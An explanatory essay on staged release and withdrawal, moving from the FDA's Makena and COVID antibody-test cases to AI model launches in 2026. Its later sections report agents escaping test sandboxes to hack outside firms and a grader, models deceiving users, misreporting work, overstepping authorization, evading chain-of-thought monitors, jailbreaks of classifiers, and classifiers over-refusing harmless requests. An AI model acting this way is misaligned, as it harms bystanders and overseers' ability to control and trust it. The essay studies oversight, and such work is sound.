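The FDA approved Makena on February 3, 2011, as a weekly injection to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously gone into labor too early. In a randomized trial, women who received the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks than women who received a placebo. Premature babies are more likely to die or fall ill, so the FDA thought that longer pregnancies would probably mean healthier babies. The trial was not designed to test whether the babies were healthier, and it had not shown that they were.

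The FDA therefore required a second trial, which enrolled nearly four times as many women. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) reports that in this trial Makena made no statistically significant difference to the babies' deaths and illnesses or to the proportion of births before 35 weeks. The larger trial had thus not reproduced the effect that had persuaded the FDA to approve the drug.

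On October 5, 2020, more than nine and a half years after the approval, the FDA's drug center proposed to withdraw it.

### Why removal took another thirty months

In its rules, the FDA calls the procedure for withdrawing an accelerated approval expedited, but the manufacturer can request a hearing. Makena's owner, AMAG, which Covis later bought, requested one within nine days and then got extra time to submit its evidence. The FDA's acting commissioner stepped aside because she had already worked on the case, and the agency's chief scientist granted the hearing in August 2021. Preparations took another year and included disputes over documents, drafting questions for an advisory committee and searching for outside experts to sit on it.

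The hearing took three days in October 2022. Both sides agreed that the second trial had not confirmed the benefit, and the committee voted 15–0 that it had not. The two sides disagreed about what followed from that.

Covis argued that the second trial was less likely to detect an effect because most of the women in it lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth. The company picked out 87 women it considered at higher risk, used a new measure of how long their pregnancies lasted, and reported a benefit. It proposed to limit Makena to such women and keep selling it during another study.

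The FDA's drug center had looked for groups in which the drug worked better and found none. It applied one of the company's analyses to similar women in the first trial and did not get the same result. It also pointed out that the new measure treated a miscarriage or stillbirth the same as a live birth. One committee member, Ellenberg, said the complaint about the trial's size would have interested her if the results had leaned toward a benefit, but they had not. Their skepticism seems right, because anyone who divides a failed trial into enough groups is likely to find one in which the drug appears to work.

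The committee voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show Makena to be effective. The member who abstained said nobody had shown it to be ineffective either. Ellenberg agreed the question was open, but she voted against the drug because a company has to show that its drug works. A new drug with the same evidence would have had little chance of approval, but because Makena was already on the market, the uncertainty became an argument for leaving it there.

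Covis also argued that removing the drug would leave women with no alternative, particularly in the minority communities where premature birth is most common, and that pharmacies might mix their own, less well-controlled versions. The FDA's drug center replied that Makena had known risks, including blood clots and allergic reactions, and no demonstrated benefit. The committee voted 14–1 against keeping the drug on the market while Covis ran another trial.

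The FDA's final decision took effect the day it was issued, April 6, 2023, without a grace period like the six months California law gave counties to keep using a rejected voting machine. The agency acknowledged that distributors had already shipped some of the drug, so pharmacies and clinics could still have had stocks.

The inspector general later examined how the FDA had approved a sample of 24 drugs and raised concerns about three of the approvals (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025). Policy & Medicine (2025) lists the three as Makena's active ingredient, the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and the muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen. The FDA had handled the other 21 without similar problems. This is fairly reassuring about the original decisions, but it doesn't show whether companies finish their trials.

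### Starting the confirmatory trial before approval

Congress changed the rules on December 29, 2022, but the law exempted withdrawals already in progress, including Makena's. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report on the trial's progress every six months. The law also revised the withdrawal procedure, and an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency could now withdraw drugs more quickly.

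If the trial has to start before approval, the company must get it going while it still needs the approval. Patients also have more reason to join, because they may have no other way to get the drug. Two members at the Makena hearing described recruiting problems that an early start avoids. Ellis, the patients' representative, said that if someone offered her a place in a trial while the drug was on sale, "I would find a way to get it" instead. Another member worried that women would distrust a drug the FDA had removed and refuse to join a new trial.

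But a company can start a trial and still take far too long to finish it. The law's effect on completion will take time to measure. The studies of cancer drugs and late trials described above cover approvals granted before the law changed. If successful drugs still need about 3.6 years to win regular approval, the first ones approved under the new law are only reaching that point now, in late 2026. RAPS reported that the *JAMA Health Forum* researchers wanted someone to monitor whether the delays shrink or the FDA needs more power.

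### Antibody tests that nobody had reviewed

Under accelerated approval, the FDA examines one set of evidence before sales begin. But on March 16, 2020, it allowed companies to sell COVID-19 antibody tests without submitting any evidence to the agency.

An antibody test checks a person's blood for signs of a past infection. It cannot reliably show whether someone is infected now, which requires a diagnostic test that detects the virus itself. In an emergency, the FDA can authorize either kind of test on weaker evidence than usual if it reasonably believes that the test may be effective and that its potential benefits outweigh its risks. Under the March policy, makers of antibody tests did not need even this authorization.

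The FDA had just seen how harmful delay could be. For weeks, the only authorized diagnostic test had come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and many laboratories could not get it to work. According to HHS OIG's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), the FDA decided to devote its limited staff to diagnostic tests. It regarded antibody tests mainly as a research tool for measuring how far the virus had spread.

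Under the policy's interim safeguards, companies had to check their own tests and notify the FDA. Each test report had to include a notice that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that the result could not diagnose or rule out an infection. Generally, only laboratories with a federal certificate for complex testing could use the tests, on the assumption that their staff could tell good tests from bad ones. The FDA planned to revisit the policy after authorizing several tests but set no date.

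Fierce Biotech reported that 37 commercial manufacturers notified the FDA within two weeks. By the end of April, 164 commercial tests were on the market. Only 12 antibody tests had received authorization by May 4, most of them in the previous few days.

### Why the safeguards failed

The FDA had designed its safeguards for researchers, but much of the demand came from people who hoped a positive result would let them return to normal life. In a March 31 letter to the health department, 113 members of Congress urged the rapid use of antibody tests. The Trump administration promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy and required insurers to provide them free. Two FDA officials later complained that insurance covered uses with no scientific support (Oakes 2021, *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*).

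The FDA also listed the unreviewed tests on its website. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021) argued in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* that the listing confused buyers and gave the tests unearned legitimacy. Some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they would detect current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97 percent, meaning that 97 of every 100 people who had never had the virus would test negative. West and colleagues put the actual figure close to 20 percent.

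Even a fairly accurate test can mislead when few people have had the disease. In May the FDA set minimum standards of 90 percent sensitivity (the share of past infections that a test detects) and 95 percent specificity (the share of people never infected who test negative). Suppose 500 people in a town of 10,000 have had the virus. A test that just meets both standards will correctly identify 450 of them, but it will give a positive result to 475 of the 9,500 who have not had it. More than half of the people who test positive will therefore not have had the virus, and they may take risks because they think they have.

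### The change of policy in May

On May 4, seven weeks after the original policy, the FDA gave commercial manufacturers ten business days to request authorization and submit their data. Companies already selling tests could continue while the agency reviewed their requests, but any that chose not to apply had to stop distributing their tests.

The government also began checking tests itself, through the National Cancer Institute, which tried each one on 30 blood samples known to contain antibodies and 80 known not to. This was quick but fairly crude, since each missed positive sample lowered a test's measured sensitivity by more than three percentage points. By early 2021 the FDA had found inadequate performance data in two-thirds of the authorization requests for tests that the institute had evaluated. Some of those tests had not reached the market, so the share of bad tests among those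 on sale may have been different.

By February 2021 the FDA had removed 225 tests from its list, sent 15 warning letters, and told border officials to watch for shipments from 88 firms. It could act much faster than it did against Makena because most of these companies had no authorization that the FDA would first have to withdraw. But West and colleagues noted that there were no recalls of tests already sold, and removing a test from the list doesn't correct the results people have already received.

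FDA officials changed their assessment of the March policy. In the May announcement, *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, Shah, the agency's deputy commissioner, and Shuren, the head of its medical device center, defended it. They wrote that flexibility had been appropriate at the time and that early access had helped scientists study the virus. Nine months later, Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA's office for diagnostic tests, called the policy "flawed" in an article. They wrote that, in hindsight, they would not have allowed sales without review "even within the limits we initially imposed", according to Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021).

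Shuren and Stenzel's later view is more convincing, because researchers could have surveyed the population with a few reviewed tests and did not need 164 unreviewed ones. The two recommended that the government prepare before the next outbreak to evaluate tests quickly, so that nobody would have to skip review.

The case for early use was stronger for diagnostic tests, because many sick people in March 2020 would otherwise have had no test at all. From February 29, the FDA let certain laboratories use their own diagnostic tests before it had reviewed them, provided that they applied for authorization later. Of the seven laboratories that notified the FDA in the first week, however, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with their test's design or validation. The FDA later found design or validation problems in 82 of 125 applications from laboratories.

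The FDA began to phase out unauthorized COVID-19 tests only in November 2021. According to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), it eventually authorized some of them, rejected others because of problems with their performance or data, and never reviewed the rest. GAO recommended that the FDA write a policy on unauthorized tests before the next emergency.

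## Staged release of AI models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.6

An AI developer that hosts its model can give a few users access first and revoke it the same day if something goes wrong, much faster than the FDA could remove bad antibody tests from the market.

### How a staged release works

At each stage, the developer decides who may use the model and what it will do for them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone.

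OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a fairly typical set of layered safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Automated classifiers check the answer for signs of misuse while the model is writing it. In riskier cases, they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the whole conversation, and the user never sees an answer that fails this review. OpenAI also reviews accounts over time, because someone planning an attack may ask a series of questions that each look innocent.

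During a stage, the developer wants to know whether people can get past these safeguards with tricks called jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one kind of answer, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. Developers hire red teams to look for both. They also measure how often the safeguards block legitimate work, since a stricter classifier stops more attacks but also annoys more programmers.

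The developer normally decides when to move to the next stage. It can also go back by closing accounts, sending risky requests to a weaker model, or switching the model off for everyone.

### GPT-2's four sizes

Staged release began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, so it initially held back the full model. It published four versions over nearly nine months, from smallest to largest by number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

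- February 14: 124 million parameters
- May: 355 million, while selected researchers received the two larger versions
- August 20: 774 million
- November 5: 1.5 billion, the full model

OpenAI said staging the release would give people time to study each model and discuss its effects before the next one came out. Some researchers thought the company was exaggerating the danger to get attention.

OpenAI learned more about GPT-2 between stages. Its partners at Cornell University surveyed readers, who gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's output, which it considered too low to rely on the detector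 alone. At that point, it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

These results could have supported either releasing the full model or withholding it. OpenAI took the small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 as a reason to release it, since the extra size added little. A cautious reader could instead have concluded that the August model was already too convincing. In May OpenAI had listed the factors it would consider, such as signs of misuse and the chance that others would copy the model, but it never said what result would hold back the next version, so nobody could say whether GPT-2 had passed.

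Outsiders also limited OpenAI's control over the release. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, more than two months before OpenAI released its own version of that size.

OpenAI published the weights at every stage, so it could withhold the next version but not take back one it had already released. With GPT-3, in 2020, it switched to hosted access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) traces the general idea, "structured access", to the researcher Toby Shevlane. All the 2026 releases described below worked this way.

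### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications by itself. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the company shared the model with 50 organizations, which used it to find and patch flaws in their own software.

Anthropic staged this release for a different reason than OpenAI had with GPT-2. The first users were there to repair software before attackers got a similar tool, so the head start was valuable even if Anthropic learned nothing from it. But its value depends on how much those users can repair before the next stage. A suitable measure for deciding when to move to that stage would be the share of serious flaws they had patched.

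Around the beginning of May, the White House said it opposed Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organizations access. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its partners and the government.

At about the same time, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models before release, with safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests the models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. All five companies take part voluntarily.

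### The June executive order

President Trump signed an order on June 2 that was meant to make this cooperation more regular. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the director of the National Security Agency the job of deciding which models have such advanced cyber capabilities that they count as "covered frontier models". The agency is to use a classified set of tests. Officials then had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

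- A developer could ask the government whether its model was covered.
- It could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- It could work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the first outside users get the model, so the order covers the start of a staged release but not the most important decision, which is when to expand access from a few trusted partners to everyone else. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if government testers find something alarming. It states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing of new models.

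IBM quoted Lauren McHugh Olende, one of its program directors, as noting that the voluntary review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Even 90 days would be short for testing a voting machine, though an AI model can become outdated in the time a laboratory takes to test one. The length of the review probably matters less than whether anyone has to act on the findings.

### Fable 5's three days on sale

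Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the order. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this kind.

Anthropic explained that it now had better safeguards. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would reach only harmless material. Anthropic called this a safety margin and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

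According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This testing was the main evidence for opening the model to the public. The 50 organizations' experience with Mythos Preview could provide a good deal of evidence about how well such a model finds software flaws, but much less about whether Fable 5's new classifiers would withstand attack.

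At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control order requiring it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

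If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which badly wanted its product back, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check the claim because Anthropic named the models it tested. The government had some reason to worry, since a method that gets one kind of request past a classifier might work for others, and nobody could rule that out on June 12. But the order was a poor match for that risk, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak as a foreign one.

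*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to an AI model. It took effect within hours, whereas California's counties had six months to stop using a rejected voting machine and the FDA took 30 months to remove Makena. But the speed also meant that Mythos 5's users, who were defending computer systems, lost access to their model, although the Amazon report concerned Fable 5.

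### How Fable 5 came back

The government also restored access in stages. On June 26 it let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

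Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the suspension is harder to justify. The new classifier blocked more harmless programming requests, and within days some users complained that Fable 5 also refused basic biology questions.

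Nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer withdraws a model. Anthropic proposed a scoring system, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate each jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what other tools already offer
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack
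- how easily others can find out about it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first item on the list. The list is sensible, and agreeing on a scale before the next dispute would help both sides. But companies that sell models, or access to them, are writing the scale that officials would use to judge those models. The government itself would need to set the score that triggers a withdrawal.

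Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but that this order did not meet that standard. It also argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same rule applied to every developer. That is probably true, since every developer's safeguards can be bypassed in similar ways.

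### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, to a small group of companies. Sol was the most capable of the three. OpenAI had shown the models to the government and, at the government's request, limited the first stage of the release to partners whose names it shared with officials.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies were participating and that the government had approved each one. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, also reported that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI said it had "shared" the participants with the government, which makes the government's role sound smaller. OpenAI did not publish the companies' names.

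Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. He added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and the people defending computer networks.

Altman was right to separate testing whether a model is safe to release from choosing which customers get it. Choosing customers can give some companies weeks of access to a tool their competitors lack, and if the list is secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials chose fairly. But it matters who has a powerful hacking tool, and intelligence agencies may know things about a customer that OpenAI doesn't. The government could address most of the objection by publishing the criteria and admitting any company that meets them.

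OpenAI could legally have refused, since the order created no licensing requirement, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's model off the market. The framework did not exist yet. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the framework's due date as August 1, more than three weeks after GPT-5.6's public release.

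### What the 13 days added

OpenAI said it wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards limited misuse while still letting legitimate users do their work. Human red-teaming continued, and automated red-teaming had already used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search for universal jailbreaks.

The public release came on July 9. Reuters, citing a single-source Axios report, said the Commerce Department had approved it after further government testing (Nair, 2026). Quartz (2026) also reported that the administration had approved it. Neither article says what the government tested or what result it required.

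OpenAI published a system card for each stage, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on June 26 and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on July 9. The two are very similar. Both rate all three models "High" in biological and chemical risk, and "High" but below the top level, "Critical", in cybersecurity. They give the same figures for health questions and for resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

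The main addition to the July card's summary is a statement that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that users whose requests are blocked can retry them on a weaker model. OpenAI may have learned from the preview that it needed safeguards this strict, or it may have planned them from the start.

Both cards also report that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user wanted when writing software, for example by taking actions nobody had asked for. OpenAI said this remained rare. The July card described the problem in the same words as the June one, so release after the preview did not depend on fixing it.

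One of OpenAI's tests partly makes up for the lack of real-world use before release. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who had allowed this, removed the last answer from each, and had Sol write a new one. An automated grader then checked the new answers for forbidden content. From the results, OpenAI predicted, for instance, that Sol would break the company's harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2.

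This method can estimate how a model will treat ordinary users before they have access to it. It works less well for people who change their behavior because the new model can do more. An attacker who had given up on GPT-5.5 might try again with Sol, but would be missing from the old conversations.

OpenAI kept testing after the release. On August 3 it added to the July card an evaluation that used GPT-Red, an AI system it had trained to attack other models. This evaluation supplemented the tests OpenAI had already reported and had not been postponed from before the release.

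### What hosting makes possible

Staged release of a hosted model avoids some of the worst problems of certifying a system before testing is finished. California could not have removed its Diebold machines before the June 2006 primary, whatever CIBER had written in its late report, but Anthropic removed Fable 5 in an evening. Being able to withdraw a model this quickly gives developers less reason to fear bad results from late tests and regulators less reason to ignore them.

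Staging also limits how many people use a system while the evidence about it is incomplete. If a serious flaw had turned up in GPT-5.6 during the preview, it would have affected about 20 companies that knew they were using an early version. By contrast, voters in Los Angeles County's 2020 primary had no such warning, and HealthCare.gov opened to 34 states at once.

A staged release doesn't usually produce a certificate. No authority found that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 met a published set of requirements, so there was no official finding for the public to misread. But the public also lost a protection, because others can check a certifier's decision against its published standard. When the Commerce Department reportedly approved GPT-5.6, it had the influence of a certifier without having to publish a standard or explain its decision.

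### Where the advantages disappear

Open weights remove the first advantage, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The original tests also lose much of their value, because people can modify the model after the developer has tested it. Toh and Jain cite Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

Hosting a model doesn't fully prevent this. Zhan and colleagues, whom Toh and Jain also cite, stripped the safeguards from a closed model through its developer's customization service. But the developer of a hosted model can detect such customers and cut them off.

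There are still good reasons to publish weights, because people can then run the model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, and audit it without the developer's permission. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, argued more broadly that the best way to find a model's real problems is to release it to everybody and then fix them. This works well for ordinary software, whose users install updates because they want the repairs, but somebody using an open model to attack hospitals won't install a new safeguard. Each stage of an open-weight release therefore needs to be safe enough to be permanent, and the tests have to include attempts to remove the safeguards.

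The second advantage, a small first group, can mislead. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to do serious harm with a model. If 20 companies each give it to 500 employees, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of these 10,000 people is such a user. If the model is then released to 100 million people, about 1,000 of them will be. The chance of seeing misuse in a preview is even lower than these figures suggest, because officials vetted the companies to keep such people out. A preview without reported problems is therefore good evidence that the model works and that its safeguards aren't too obstructive, but almost no evidence about misuse.

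Red teams fill some of this gap because they try to cause harm on purpose. But testers attacked Fable 5 for thousands of hours, and the Amazon jailbreak still became a national security dispute three days after launch. Developers can learn more from the stages by adding less carefully chosen users, perhaps a few thousand ordinary subscribers, before they open a model to everyone.

Finally, a developer may widen access because enough time has passed rather than because of anything it has learned. On June 26, OpenAI already said it planned to release GPT-5.6 broadly "in the coming weeks". According to Axios, the government supported the plan unless further testing raised concerns, so the release was at least somewhat conditional. But neither OpenAI nor the government said publicly what would count as a concern. Switzerland's old rules for internet voting had faults, but they stated what had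 to be proved about a system before more people could use it. OpenAI could have set similar conditions in June, for example by naming the kind of jailbreak that would postpone the public release and the highest share of legitimate requests that its safeguards would be allowed to block.

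## GPT-6 Astra and safety reviews that begin before release

GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 went through most of their tests before the public could use them, but a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves using software tools. The agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

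### A break-in during a test

OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

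Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On July 30 Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta reported a similar case in August. In September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

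None of these organizations had agreed to a trial. The tests were meant to protect the public from a dangerous model, but they exposed outsiders to it before anyone had decided whether to release it. The risk inside the companies may also be greater than that from their products. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* summarizes an Axios report that some unreleased models are far more capable than the ones on sale.

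OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, already covered part of this problem. It requires safeguards before a "High" model is deployed, and also during development if a model reaches "Critical", whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But OpenAI learns how dangerous a model is largely by testing it, so the first tests may happen before the stricter rule applies. It would be safer to treat each new frontier model as Critical until tests show that it isn't.

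OpenAI later replayed the recorded incident with improved monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Somebody watching the original incident would have had plenty of time to stop them. The replay was an easy test, though, because the engineers already knew what their system had to catch.

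On September 20, a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, a much better response than in July. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

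### GPT-6 Astra's release

OpenAI was preparing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, while dealing with the break-in. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached that level. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It was also rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

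OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical and began releasing it two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

OpenAI restricted the number of users and what the model would do. The limit on users was weak. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that a limited set of organizations would get the model that day and that all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers would get it "over the coming days". It announced the wide release before the first customers could have reported anything. The public version also refused advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. This second restriction was the more useful safeguard because it did not lapse after a few days.

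OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model", meaning the one that best follows its developers' and users' intentions. The company had drawn on the Hugging Face incident to build a new test of whether a model would go beyond its authorized target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when it ran without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did.

A score of zero is encouraging, but it covers one kind of failure, in a test that OpenAI designed after seeing that failure. A model can pass such a test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to include. OpenAI also reported the score in its own launch announcement.

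### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back

On September 28 OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had not reliably stayed within its scope and authorization, and it had not reported its work to users well enough.

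According to the Wall Street Journal's interview with Jain, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It would also go ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

Jain said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. The new model was better than earlier ones at persisting with a difficult task. Associated Press (2026) noted that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior. Ordinary product tests could easily reward the persistence that worried the safety team.

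This decision is good evidence that an internal review can stop a release. It was also a relatively easy decision, because OpenAI still had a strong product to sell in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. New York's counties, by contrast, had no other new machines to use in 2009.

On November 18, OpenAI still described GPT-6.1 Astra as held back. It had hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6, and it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rates both models Critical in cybersecurity in the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to help build better AI.

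On most alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The new models may well have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but without a published limit for the fault, outsiders can't tell whether they had improved enough to pass or OpenAI had become more tolerant.

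### Reviews between research, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes a system that does not wait for public release. It divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model advances:

- In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments.
- In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work.
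- In external deployment, people and organizations outside the company get it.

The safeguards change as the model moves from training to internal use. During training, OpenAI does not yet trust the model to behave well, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees use a model with company files and tools, isolation offers less protection, and safety depends more on the model's own behavior and on limits built into the surrounding software. OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools. IT之家 reported that OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

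Requiring a safety review before internal use is an improvement. An employee's agent may have access to source code and internal systems that customers never see, and a mistake there could affect how OpenAI builds its next model.

OpenAI also wants developers to justify training with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Developers break a broad claim, such as "this model will not work against us", into narrower claims that a critic can check. They might argue that training did not reward the model for undermining them, that determined testers could not provoke such behavior, and that monitors would notice it. They also have to explain why the tests are enough, which a list of test scores would not require. If a test is unfinished, the claim that depends on it visibly lacks support.

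OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they probably could not yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

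The quality of a safety case depends on its evidence, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that good evidence is hard to gather. Testers can't put a model in every situation it might meet, so they use samples. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works.

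In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect from a model that recognizes a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in practice, so the scores were useful for ranking models. But a release decision requires estimating whether a model is safe enough, which is harder than ranking.

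To find rarer failures, OpenAI gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI says it plans to make this auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases as the work matures.

### Anthropic's November delays

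On November 30 Anthropic announced that it was slowing down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws on frontier AI and described steps his company was taking without waiting for them.

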